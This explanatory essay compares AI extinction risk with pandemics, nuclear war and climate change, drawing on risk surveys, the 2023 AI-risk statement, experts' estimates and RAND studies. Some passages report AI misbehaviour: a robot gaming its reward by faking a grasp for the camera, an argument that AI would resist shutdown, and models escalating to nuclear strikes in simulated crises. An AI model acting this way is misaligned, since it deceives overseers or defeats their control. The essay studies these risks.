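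War also rose in importance. allAfrica reports that it was the only risk in the top six on all four of the UN's measures: importance, imminence, connections with other risks, and lack of preparedness. It would be reasonable to rank war first overall on that basis, although respondents rated climate inaction as more important, and people can think a danger is close without thinking it is the worst one.

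The UN's key findings don't include a new overall rank for AI, which was 17th in 2024, but the regional results give some idea of the change. Over the following two years, AI-related risks entered the top ten in Europe and North America, and concern grew further in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, where AI was already in the top ten. Pandemics and biological threats were in the top ten in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Sub-Saharan Africa in 2024, but are no longer in the top ten in any region. Pandemics led AI by only 1.1 points in 2024. Since then, concern about AI has risen sharply and concern about biological risks has fallen the most, so AI very probably now ranks above pandemics.

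Respondents also have little confidence in the institutions that would have to deal with AI. According to Xinhua, AI ranked 24th of the 28 risks for preparedness, where 28th is the worst. Cybersecurity came 26th and geoengineering disasters 27th. On the same scale, AI ranked 21st in 2024. But its score then was almost the same as those of the risks ranked next to it, so a fall of three places does not show that institutions have become much worse at handling AI. People may just expect more of them now.

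Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026), a survey produced with the insurance company AXA, found that AI had become experts' top concern, ahead of climate change. Each organisation chose its own respondents and list of risks, so this result and the UN's can both be right, but they are not successive measurements of the same quantity.

### What leaders' perceptions can show

Neither survey provides the numbers needed to compare expected losses. The World Economic Forum asked respondents to rate severity from 1 to 7, so someone who expects AI to cause mass unemployment and someone who expects it to kill everyone could both answer 7. The ratings of two risks can differ by a factor of seven at most, while their expected losses can differ by a factor of millions, as in the invented example at the start.

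Combining likelihood with severity, as the UN does, only partly solves this. Organisations often multiply the two ratings. If each runs from 1 to 7, a catastrophe that would end humanity but seems very unlikely might get 7 for severity and 1 for likelihood, for a score of 7. A near-certain nuisance with 2 for severity and 7 for likelihood would score 14. The UN's exact formula may differ, but any score built from short rating scales will tend to underrate improbable disasters. Ord's table and the tournament's forecasts do not have this problem, though their probabilities may be wrong.

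Neither list includes extinction as a separate risk. The World Economic Forum came closest when it asked about the general outlook and let respondents choose "stormy", meaning that global catastrophic risks were looming. About 8% chose it for the next two years and 19% for the next ten. They did not have to say what kind of catastrophe they had in mind or how likely it was. When the Forum asked the same question about technological risks alone, 18% expected the next ten years to be calm or stable, a more optimistic view than for any other category. Many respondents evidently think that AI could do serious harm but do not expect technology to produce a global catastrophe.

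Recent events strongly affect the answers. Economic confrontation rose eight places in the Forum's two-year ranking after a year of disputes over trade policy, and pandemics have faded as Covid has receded. Some of these changes are reasonable, since leaders who see diplomatic relations getting worse have good reason to expect war sooner. But the end of one pandemic is little evidence of when the next will start, and Ord found no clear fall in the risk in 2024. Surveys that follow the news can therefore pick up new dangers quickly but underrate old ones.

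Some of the movement may come from changes in who responded. The UN added about 200 people and 19 countries between its surveys, and the World Economic Forum used 909 responses one year and 1,302 the next. A panel with a few more technology executives or fewer public health officials would produce different averages even if nobody had changed their mind.

The surveyors measure perceptions and do not claim to forecast. Saadia Zahidi, a managing director at the World Economic Forum, writes in the preface that its report "does not offer predictions". The United Nations argues that perceptions are worth measuring because they reflect what people value, help set institutions' priorities, and determine how much support a policy will get. On this view, technical estimates are important, but a government also needs to know whether its partners will agree to act on them.

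This is a good reason to run the surveys but a weaker one for using them to allocate funding. A diplomat who wants an agreement on AI can learn from the UN's results that concern has spread to Europe and North America. A health official can learn that pandemic funding will be harder to defend than it was in 2024. Neither can learn from the surveys how large the danger is. If governments funded whatever ranked highest, they would be treating their current worries as evidence that those worries are justified.

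The UN cautions that environmental risks have slipped down the list because they have become less visible, not less dangerous, and that issues which attract less attention often lose funding, allAfrica reports. Pandemics could lose funding in the same way. If leaders' falling concern leads governments to spend less on vaccines and disease surveillance, the next outbreak will do more harm.

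## Public statements that set AI beside pandemics and nuclear war

The leaders in these surveys scored each risk separately and in private. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, instead asked prominent people to compare AI with other dangers in public. Its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published with the signatories' names on 30 May 2023, says that reducing extinction risk from AI should be "a global priority alongside" other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

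### What the signatories agreed to

*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 people who worked in AI had signed the statement by the day it was published. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, but Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with them and led AI research at Meta at the time, did not. A few signatories knew the other dangers well, including Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the United Nations, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist.

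The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI is about priority, and gives no probability, date or account of how AI might kill everyone. Its word "alongside" could mean that preventing extinction by AI belongs on the list of problems governments work on, or, more strongly, that it deserves as much effort as preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, took the stronger reading in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), where he called for the same level of effort that the world had put into nuclear risks. The release's headline went further and put the risk "on scale with nuclear war", a claim about size that was not in the statement people signed.

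People with very different estimates of the risk from AI could sign the sentence. Ord's 10% is a good reason to sign, but so is the superforecasters' 0.38%, since they too gave AI the largest share of any extra money. The signatures are good evidence that many leading researchers take the danger seriously, but they don't indicate whether those researchers think AI is more or less dangerous than a pandemic.

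The comparison is also uneven, because it covers only extinction from AI but pandemics and nuclear wars of any size. Someone might care about pandemics because they are likely to kill millions, and about AI because of a small chance that it kills everyone, and could sign the statement without having compared the two.

Hendrycks told Roose that he kept the statement short because a menu of 30 proposals would have diluted the message. John Mecklin, who edits the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote in CJR (2023), a journalism review, that the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it. One signatory, Kasirzadeh, later proposed an "accumulative" hypothesis that does not require a sudden takeover. Few people at the leading AI companies had signed an open letter two months earlier that demanded a six-month pause in training the largest models.

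The signatures also don't show what share of researchers agree. The Center first showed the sentence to a few well-known experts. It then spread to the companies, where some employees signed. Nobody has published how many people saw it and declined to sign.

### Climate change and Hinton's comparison

The Center did not explain in the statement or the press release why it left out climate change. Several readers of *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post announcing the text, thought the reason was tactical. Many people would refuse to put AI on a par with climate change, and in the United States the comparison might anger the left, who would think it belittled climate change, and the right, who would take it as a sign that AI risk was just as political. Another reader thought nuclear war and pandemics were closer parallels because they involve fewer actors and cause harm more abruptly.

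Ord gives nuclear war and climate change the same 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so a difference in size does not obviously explain naming nuclear war and omitting climate change. One reader regretted the omission because they thought climate change was the one major risk that the world was handling well. If AI gets only as much attention as pandemics and nuclear weapons do, that may still be too little.

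The climate campaigner Bill McKibben signed the letter anyway. He told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, that he had watched the world ignore warnings about the climate 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time.

Hinton, who had just left Google, said in an interview in early May 2023 that AI could be a "more urgent" threat to humanity than climate change, according to Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023). He did not want to play down climate change, which he called "a huge risk, too", as quoted in PetaPixel's *Expert Says AI May Pose More Urgent Threat Than Climate Change* (2023). But he thought the remedies for AI were less clear. "It's not at all clear what you should do," he said, as quoted in Daniel's *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat* (2023).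 The main remedy for climate change, burning less fossil fuel, is well known, even if governments find it hard to apply.

Hinton here ranks AI and climate change by tractability, or how readily people can solve them, not by how much harm they would do. He could think that climate change will kill more people than AI and still call AI more urgent.

His reasoning also seems to conflict with the framework from 80,000 Hours, which gives a *lower* priority to problems that are harder to solve, because an extra dollar achieves less. The conflict is partly about timing. If nobody knows the remedy, finding one may take many years, so someone who expects dangerous AI soon has a reason to start the research now, even if each dollar has only a small chance of helping.

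### The Doomsday Clock

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* combines all these dangers in one judgement, the Doomsday Clock, which it has published since 1947. Midnight on the clock stands for global catastrophe. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) reports that the Bulletin moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight on 27 January 2026, the closest it has ever been. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board sets the time after consulting a board of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates.

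In 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its Doomsday Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, and its announcement named nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and disruptive technologies such as AI as the main factors. The Bulletin's board does not publish a separate time for each factor, so the new setting could reflect a large rise in nuclear danger and hardly any in the danger from AI, or the reverse. The seconds are also not probabilities, so a move of four seconds, about 4.5% of 89, does not mean that the chance of catastrophe rose by 4.5%.

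It makes some sense for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' board to judge these risks together. Its main complaint in 2026 was that rivalry between great powers was destroying the cooperation needed to reduce all of them, and a common cause like that is hard to divide among individual risks. In the passage that JST, Japan's science and technology agency, quotes from the board's statement, AI is the only named danger described as a "potential threat". The Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) opens its section on technology with language models that make errors in critical processes, which is a much broader worry than extinction. A reader can conclude that the board now counts AI among the major dangers, but not where it would rank AI among them.

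### Personal estimates

Individuals sometimes give numbers. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and gave his own estimate, reported in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). News reports listed Hubinger's estimate alongside older ones from Hinton, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

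| Person | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI causes human extinction | None reported | 10% to 20% |
| Elon Musk | "The risk", not further defined | None reported | As high as 20% |
| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported | 25% |

The order of this table doesn't show who is most worried, because the estimates cover different events. Amodei's number is the highest, but it also covers the broadest event. Things could go really badly without human extinction, for instance if a dictator used AI to take permanent control. Amodei's estimate for extinction is 10% if extinction makes up two fifths of the outcomes he has in mind, and just over 1% if it makes up a twentieth. Hubinger might well be more worried than Amodei.

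The period each estimate covers matters as much. A 10% risk in every decade adds up to about 41% over fifty years, because the chance of surviving all five decades is 0.9^5, or about 59%. But if the 10% risk is confined to the next decade, the fifty-year risk is also 10%. Converting Hubinger's estimate into one for the century therefore requires a further forecast of what happens after 2036.

A ranking also needs figures for the other risks, and none of these four estimates comes with a comparable one for nuclear war or a pandemic. Coxon wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger", but he gave no numbers, and his comparison doesn't cover natural pandemics because they are not a human activity.

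The people who give these numbers may also mean something different by them than outsiders assume. Axios notes that inside an AI company "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while outsiders compare it with the risk they would accept from an aeroplane. Selection also affects the numbers, as it did for the tournament's specialists. A reader of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that people who think AGI is far off are less likely to work on AI safety.

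### The sceptics' case

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to the Center's statement on the day it came out. They accepted that recent progress might have raised the chance of a rogue system wiping out humanity, but argued that preventing this was not a global priority, because a priority should be urgent as well as important. They pointed to more urgent dangers: Covid-19 was still spreading, the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and climate change was already under way.

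They also argued that the signatories faced a dilemma. If existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies should shut down their data centres at once. If the danger depends on a scientific advance that nobody can predict, then inequality, surveillance and other harms that AI already causes should come first. They added that whatever a rogue AI might do, a "rogue human" with AI's help is far more likely to do it first.

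The dilemma leaves out a third possibility, that the danger is some years away and the precautions will take just as long to develop. Hubinger holds a similar view. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that he called the risk from existing models "low" but feared that AI might soon begin to improve itself. The argument about rogue humans is stronger, but it concerns which kind of AI risk deserves attention. It does little to lower AI's rank, since misuse is also an AI risk.

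Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the sceptical view in the essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They argue that a new method changes the world only when people build products from it and organisations rearrange their work around those products. This takes decades, which leaves time to notice and correct problems. They also argue that a very capable system gains power only if people give it access and authority, and that people can limit both with audits, monitoring and ordinary security. They conclude that governments should concentrate on making society resilient to many kinds of failure, instead of staking policy on one speculative catastrophe.

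If they are right, a sudden takeover is very unlikely and AI should rank well below nuclear war as an extinction risk. The argument is most convincing for hospitals, courts and factories, which adopt new tools slowly. It is weaker for AI research, because an AI company can use its own models to build better ones without waiting for anyone else to adopt them. Axios reported in September 2026 that AI's ability to speed up AI research had increased sharply within a year. A system that breaks into computers also does not need anyone to grant it authority. Neither point shows that people would lose control, but both mean less of the time for correction that the essay relies on.

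LeCun thinks a nuclear holocaust is much more likely than an AI catastrophe. He has long argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, which he attributes in humans to their evolution as social animals. But Ord's argument that an AI system would have a reason to resist shutdown does not depend on such a desire. The two disagree about whether engineers can build capable systems that do not tend to resist shutdown, and a comparison with human instincts cannot settle that.

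Other sceptics doubt that anyone can usefully plan for such distant events. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that the unknowns multiply as forecasts reach further ahead, so existing problems are a better subject for debate. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* takes a middle position, arguing that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks but also develop protections, which will be needed as systems approach human intelligence. Both arguments are weaker if advanced AI arrives sooner than the articles assume.

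### What AI researchers worry about most

Sceptics can also cite a large survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote to 99,516 people who had posted papers on AI and related fields, and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. Respondents answered one question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", in their own words, and the researchers sorted 3,718 answers by hand into up to three categories each.

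Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as a normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and that a few powerful voices have given the public a misleading picture of the field.

The result shows that extinction is not most researchers' main worry. But existential risk is only one of several categories that cover the loss of human control. A separate 4.0% of answers were about alignment and control, and 1.0% were about humans losing their agency. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" for this reason. Existential risk ranks 16th on its own, but combined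 with alignment and control it could reach 7.4%, just ahead of jobs in fourth place. The true total is lower if some answers fell into both categories. An answer about an AI-designed plague might have been sorted under malicious use.

A person's greatest worry also doesn't show how likely they think extinction is. In 2023 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led a survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers for probabilities. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A researcher could give that answer and still name misinformation as the greatest worry, because it is happening now.

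Each survey has critics. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they could foresee the future and hides their uncertainty. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in Grace's survey and regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether researchers are concerned about extinction. An open question avoids suggesting extinction to respondents, but it cannot show how many would consider it a serious possibility if asked directly.

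The low response rate may also have affected the results, since only 7.6% of the people invited to the 2024 survey started it and about 5% finished. The answers are also more than two years old. About half of the respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 5% of this group named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. If recent progress has persuaded more researchers that AGI is coming, a new survey might find a higher figure, though 5% would still be a minority.

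The 3.4% figure measures how extinction ranks among worries about AI. It cannot be used to rank AI against other global dangers, because neither survey asked researchers to compare AI with nuclear war or pandemics.

### Who gains from alarm

Many critics of the 2023 statement suspected the motives of the executives who signed it. Meyer thought they liked its lack of detail, which made their technology sound powerful without committing them to anything. Lazar and colleagues warned that the rules these companies proposed would entrench the companies' power, and distrusted people who hope to profit from bringing fire and also to "be trusted as the firefighters". The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* said OpenAI had a commercial motive, because competitors could copy ChatGPT from published research and the company had few other ways to protect its lead. A large company can afford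 costly safety rules that would ruin a small rival. Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* added that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and makes countries race to build it.

In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) replied to that editorial, criticising the wish to set aside the question of existential risk or leave it for the distant future. Defenders of the statement also pointed out that most signatories were academics, who would not profit from rules that favoured large companies. One reader of the forum post replied that professors benefit in another way, because signing a letter about extinction is easier than changing their own work to reduce present harms.

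The suspicion that such warnings were marketing returned in 2026, because Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public at a value of perhaps $2 trillion. But Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one, which would be an odd way to market a company to investors. Coxon denied that the warnings were a stunt and wrote that many executives sound calmer in public than in private. He had just resigned, and Hinton had left Google before speaking out, so neither had an obvious commercial reason to exaggerate.

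Companies can gain from playing down the danger too. In 2023 LeCun argued that AI models should be open to everyone, while Meta, his employer at the time, was releasing models that strict safety rules might have prevented it from sharing. A financial interest is a good reason to give less weight to what someone says about a risk, whether they call it large or small, but it doesn't change the size of the risk.

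## RAND's studies of AI as a cause of other catastrophes

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement listed AI separately from pandemics and nuclear war. But AI could also help to start a pandemic or a nuclear war, and it is unclear which risk such a catastrophe should be counted under. RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, has published two studies relevant to this problem. In 2024, RAND researchers compared AI with five other hazards. In 2025, RAND researchers asked whether AI could cause human extinction by means of nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate.

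### An assessment of six hazards

A 2022 US law requires the Department of Homeland Security and its emergency-management agency to coordinate an assessment of the global catastrophic risks of the next 30 years. They asked for help from a research centre that RAND runs for the department. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) sets out what researchers know about AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts.

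RAND's researchers judged each hazard by four kinds of consequence: deaths, damage to ecosystems, damage to economies and governments, and "reduced human capability", which means a loss of health, social ties or control over one's surroundings. They sorted deaths into broad bands, from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more", and rated the other three by how severe, widespread and long-lasting the damage would be. They looked beyond deaths because a disaster could kill fairly few people and still bring down governments.

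| Hazard | Likelihood | Trend over ten years | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Increasing | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Increasing | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Climate change | 2°C of warming likely, over 4°C less than 1% | Increasing | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
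| Severe pandemic | No figure | Increasing | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for accidents and attacks |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Constant | Clear record of past eruptions, with gaps |
| Asteroid or comet causing global devastation | About once in 10 million years | Constant or decreasing | Geological record and telescope surveys |

Only the last two rows can be turned into a probability for the law's 30-year period. A supereruption has about a 0.2% chance in that time, and a globally devastating impact about three in a million. The figure for warming above 4°C is also a probability, though well below Halstead's 5%.

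Willis and colleagues chose not to rank the hazards by probability. They would have had low confidence in any figure for a danger as new as AI, and they doubted that a structured survey of experts would help. They also thought that reducing hazards with such different causes to single numbers "would submerge more information than it would reveal". The 2022 tournament and the Lancet Commission relied on the kind of estimate that Willis and colleagues distrust.

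Their caution is reasonable, but a department with a fixed budget must still decide how much to spend on AI and how much on asteroids. Any split implies some view of how likely each disaster is, so planners who have no published estimate will use a private one.

Willis and colleagues expect the risk from AI to increase as the technology advances and spreads, but they say the uncertainties are too large to determine with any confidence by how much. They thought there was not enough evidence that AI's effects on other dangers would lead to a global catastrophe in the period they studied. One of their examples of AI failure is a lawyer who filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. Systems have improved a great deal since then, so their judgement about the evidence is due for review, although better systems do not necessarily mean higher risk.

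RAND's researchers found fewer measures to take against AI than against the other hazards. Governments can stockpile food and medicine for a nuclear war, but for AI the table of measures lists "not applicable" under response and recovery, because nobody knows what outcome to prepare for. AI was also the only hazard for which the researchers knew of no technical or logistical measure against the catastrophic risk, so the remaining options were regulation and research.

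### How AI could make other disasters more likely

Willis and colleagues' main claim about AI is that it amplifies other risks, mostly those that depend on human decisions. People might use AI to cause a catastrophe on purpose, or AI systems might fail in ways that are hard to notice and correct. Existing systems and their near successors would be enough for this, without superintelligence, so someone who finds a machine takeover absurd could still accept the claim.

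Part of the argument is that AI can give specialised knowledge to people who lack it, including people who want to do harm. Willis and colleagues add that this matters only if the knowledge was not available elsewhere and lacking it was the main thing holding those people back. An attacker who lacks materials, money or practical experience is not much more dangerous after reading a good explanation. For pathogens, researchers dispute how much of the difficulty is knowledge and how much is laboratory skill.

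AI can also speed up decisions by analysing data in seconds, which leaves less time to notice mistakes. People who work with automated systems tend to stop checking them. Researchers first studied this habit, called automation complacency, in aviation, and have since seen it in medicine and in military use of automated weapons. Human supervision is therefore a weaker safeguard than it might appear, especially if the system is nearly always right.

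AI can also affect what people believe. During Argentina's 2023 presidential election, one campaign made a fake video of the opposing candidate explaining how a market in human organs would work. A fake like this is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. But governments need people's trust to get them to evacuate a city or accept a vaccine, and people who have seen many convincing fakes may reasonably doubt a real warning.

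Institutions may come under strain even when nobody intends harm, because it is hard to specify exactly what an AI system should do. Social media companies wanted more advertising revenue, so they set their algorithms to maximise engagement. Divisive posts get more engagement, so the algorithms showed people more of them. Willis and colleagues call this a specification failure. In a laboratory example, researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball by rewarding it whenever a human observer thought it had succeeded. The robot learned to hover its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to be holding the ball.

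An AI system can also fail when it is used in conditions unlike those in its training data. Researchers found that commercial face-analysis programs made errors on up to 35.7% of darker-skinned women but on no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, because most of the training images showed lighter-skinned people. Nobody has training data from a nuclear war, so a system that warns of one would have to learn from exercises and simulations, and might be least reliable in a real crisis.

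All of this makes it plausible that AI amplifies other risks, but it does not show that the effect is large. Printing, electricity and the internet also spread dangerous knowledge and falsehoods and strained institutions. Moving AI up a ranking of catastrophic risks would require an estimate of how much more likely it makes each disaster, which Willis and colleagues do not give.

### Whether AI also makes disasters less likely

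AI could also reduce these risks. Willis and colleagues expect it to help people develop vaccines and medicines, detect outbreaks, track asteroids, and find new ways to limit climate change. They think the right measure for AI is "net risk," the risk that remains after accounting for a technology's benefits and any precautions, but they do not try to calculate it.

Some of AI's benefits can offset very little added risk. If AI eliminated the risk of a devastating asteroid or comet impact over the next 30 years, a three-in-a-million increase in the chance of an equally destructive nuclear war would cancel the gain. The optimists have a much stronger case on pandemics, because the existing risk is large and better vaccines would help against both natural outbreaks and attacks.

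AI could also save lives in most years and still increase expected deaths. Suppose AI prevents 100,000 deaths a year from ordinary diseases but adds a small yearly chance of a disaster that kills a billion people. The two effects balance if that chance is 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 1,000, AI causes 900,000 more deaths a year than it prevents, on average. At 1 in 100,000, it prevents 90,000 more than it causes. The benefits would show up in health statistics long before anyone could tell which of these probabilities is right.

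Measuring AI's net effect directly would require comparing the world with an otherwise identical one without AI. Trials can provide part of the answer. Researchers can measure whether AI helps a computer network's attackers more than its defenders, and by how much. They can also check whether AI-assisted surveillance finds outbreaks earlier, and how often an AI warning system raises false alarms that people would have caught.

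Such trials would still not measure how quickly each side adopts the technology. A hospital or a government may take years to approve a new system, while an attacker needs no approval. An attacker also has to succeed only once, although a defender who finds a solution can often share it with everyone immediately. The answer will probably differ by hazard, so a single verdict on whether AI raises or lowers catastrophic risk would not be very useful for policy.

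### Nuclear war

Willis and colleagues describe several ways AI could lead to nuclear war. In the simplest, which they consider the least likely, a badly designed system with a role in nuclear command causes a detonation that no human intended.

In a much more likely case, people still make the decision but base it on bad information. A decision-support system wrongly reports that enemy missiles are on their way, and a leader orders retaliation. The error could come from a fault in the system or from tampering.

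AI could also tempt a leader to start a war on purpose. Each nuclear power is deterred partly because its rival could survive an attack and strike back. If a leader believed that sensors and AI could find all the rival's weapons, a first strike might seem likely to succeed. The belief would be dangerous even if it were false. The rival might also fear such a strike and prepare to launch sooner, which would leave less time to check whether a warning was real.

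AI could raise the risk of nuclear war even if militaries keep it out of their nuclear forces. It could help hackers compromise a command system, and its wide use for military deception could destroy what trust exists between rivals.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was political and had no means of verification. It mainly addresses the loss of human control over that decision, which Willis and colleagues think is the least likely possibility. A human would still be in control if a president ordered retaliation because of a false alarm or gambled on a first strike. To deal with those cases, an agreement would have to cover how governments test warning systems and how much time leaders have to decide.

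Researchers have also had language models play the leaders of rival countries in simulated crises, choosing between talks, threats and attacks. In some games the models escalated to nuclear strikes. That is a good reason to keep them away from such decisions, but it is little evidence of how likely a war is. The models have nothing at stake, their choices can change with the wording of the instructions, and no nuclear power is known to let a language model decide whether to launch. The same games would also need to be run with people, because if human players escalate just as often, the results do not show that AI adds to the danger.

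Other RAND researchers are fairly calm about these risks. They wrote an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* titled "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't". RAND promoted the article in a November 2025 newsletter and advised readers not to lose sleep over the possibility.

However, AI could add a good deal of risk even if it would "probably not" cause a war. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year without AI and 1.2% with it. If a war broke out, AI would most likely not be the reason, since five sixths of the risk would exist without it. But the total chance of war over 30 years would rise from about 26% to about 30%. AI might instead lower the risk, for example by giving officers an independent check on a suspicious radar signal.

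### Climate change

The link between AI and climate change is weaker. Willis and colleagues suggest that AI with the wrong aims, or too much reliance on AI, could lead to heavy use of resources. Data centres' demand for electricity is a more immediate concern. The International Energy Agency estimated that they used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030.

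That figure covers all data centres, including those that store email and stream films, so AI accounts for only part of it. Electricity generation is also only one source of greenhouse gases, so the share of total emissions is smaller still. Data centres can cause serious local problems with power and water, but at this scale they do not turn moderate warming into extreme warming.

If AI came to cause 1% of the world's emissions, it could offset them by cutting the other 99% by only about 1%. It might do this by running power grids more efficiently, reducing waste in factories, or helping researchers find better battery materials and engineers design wind turbines. But efficiency can also make energy services cheaper, so that people use more of them, and AI can help companies find oil. Nobody can yet be sure whether AI will cut emissions more than it adds to them.

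Better forecasts are a separate benefit. More accurate warnings of storms and heatwaves reduce the expected deaths from climate change but not the probability of 4°C of warming. Whether they count as reducing "climate risk" depends on which of these two measures a ranking uses.

On present evidence, AI's effect on climate change is too small, and its direction too uncertain, to alter how either risk ranks. This could change if AI greatly sped up economic growth, which might raise emissions faster but also speed up the development of clean energy.

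### The 2025 study of extinction

Even if AI makes other catastrophes more likely, they may not be large enough to kill everyone. RAND researchers led by Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, examined this in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* through three scenarios, in which AI helps bring about a nuclear war, creates and releases pathogens, or manipulates the climate to do harm. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) describes these scenarios as wargames.

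Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that extinction caused by AI is possible but extremely difficult to bring about, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. They considered nuclear war and climate change unlikely routes to extinction, and pandemics a bigger threat. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also expected many people to survive a nuclear war. The 2024 assessment does not contradict these views, because Willis and colleagues said only that the ecological damage from a nuclear war *could* cause extinction.

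Extinction would be difficult to cause because a disaster that killed 99.9% of the world's 8 billion people would still leave 8 million alive. Reducing the population below 5,000, the tournament's threshold for extinction, would require killing more than 99.9999%. A single war or outbreak is unlikely to do that, and an AI system that tried to hunt down the survivors would need electricity, repairs and spare parts after the people who provide them had died.

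The Sociable reports that AI could still cause considerable devastation under three conditions: someone programs it to, it has enough access to critical systems, and people give it the power to make decisions. These conditions suggest withholding access and authority from AI, as does Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. That would do more against misuse than against an AI that broke into the systems.

Some readers also objected to the study's scope. A nuclear winter that killed billions of people but left some alive would not count as extinction, so the study's conclusion offers little reassurance about that outcome or about other existential catastrophes that leave people alive.

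The study is also limited to scenarios that people have thought of. A system more intelligent than its designers might find another way, or might combine several. This is a fair objection, but it would apply to any study that reached a reassuring conclusion, however careful. The study is most reasonably read as evidence that extinction is less likely by the three routes it covers, and as weaker evidence about the total risk of extinction.

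Vermeer ranks AI below pandemics and nuclear war, the other two dangers in the 2023 statement, which he calls "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom" in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Yet his study treats AI as a possible cause of both, and pathogens as the more serious of its routes to extinction. Someone who agreed with him could rank AI low and pandemics high while believing that AI was one of the main reasons to fear a pandemic.

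### Counting the same risk twice

An invented example shows how this affects a ranking. Suppose AI causes 3 points of risk, and 1 of those points comes from pathogens made with AI's help. Pandemics unrelated to AI cause 1 more point. The total is 4 points, and there are two sensible ways to divide it.

| Sorted by cause | Points | Sorted by mechanism | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3 | Pathogens | 2 |
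| Pandemics without AI | 1 | AI by other routes | 2 |
| Total | 4 | Total | 4 |

AI leads pathogens by 3 points to 1 when we sort the risks by cause, and the two tie at 2 points each when we sort by mechanism. Both tables are correct, but adding AI's 3 points from the cause table to the pathogens' 2 from the mechanism table gives 5 points and counts AI-made pathogens twice.

This mistake is easy to make with published rankings because they classify risks differently. Willis and colleagues discuss engineered pathogens mainly under pandemics, whereas the Lancet Commission counts biological weapons made with AI under malicious AI. Willis and colleagues also sensibly chart "unaligned" artificial general intelligence separately from AI's effects on existing risks.

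The overlap is less of a problem for deciding what to do. In the example, making AI completely safe would remove 3 points, and stopping every dangerous pathogen would remove 2. Each figure is the correct benefit of one policy on its own. Doing both would remove 4 points instead of 5, because either policy would prevent the AI-made pathogens. A government that had solved one problem would therefore gain less from solving the other.

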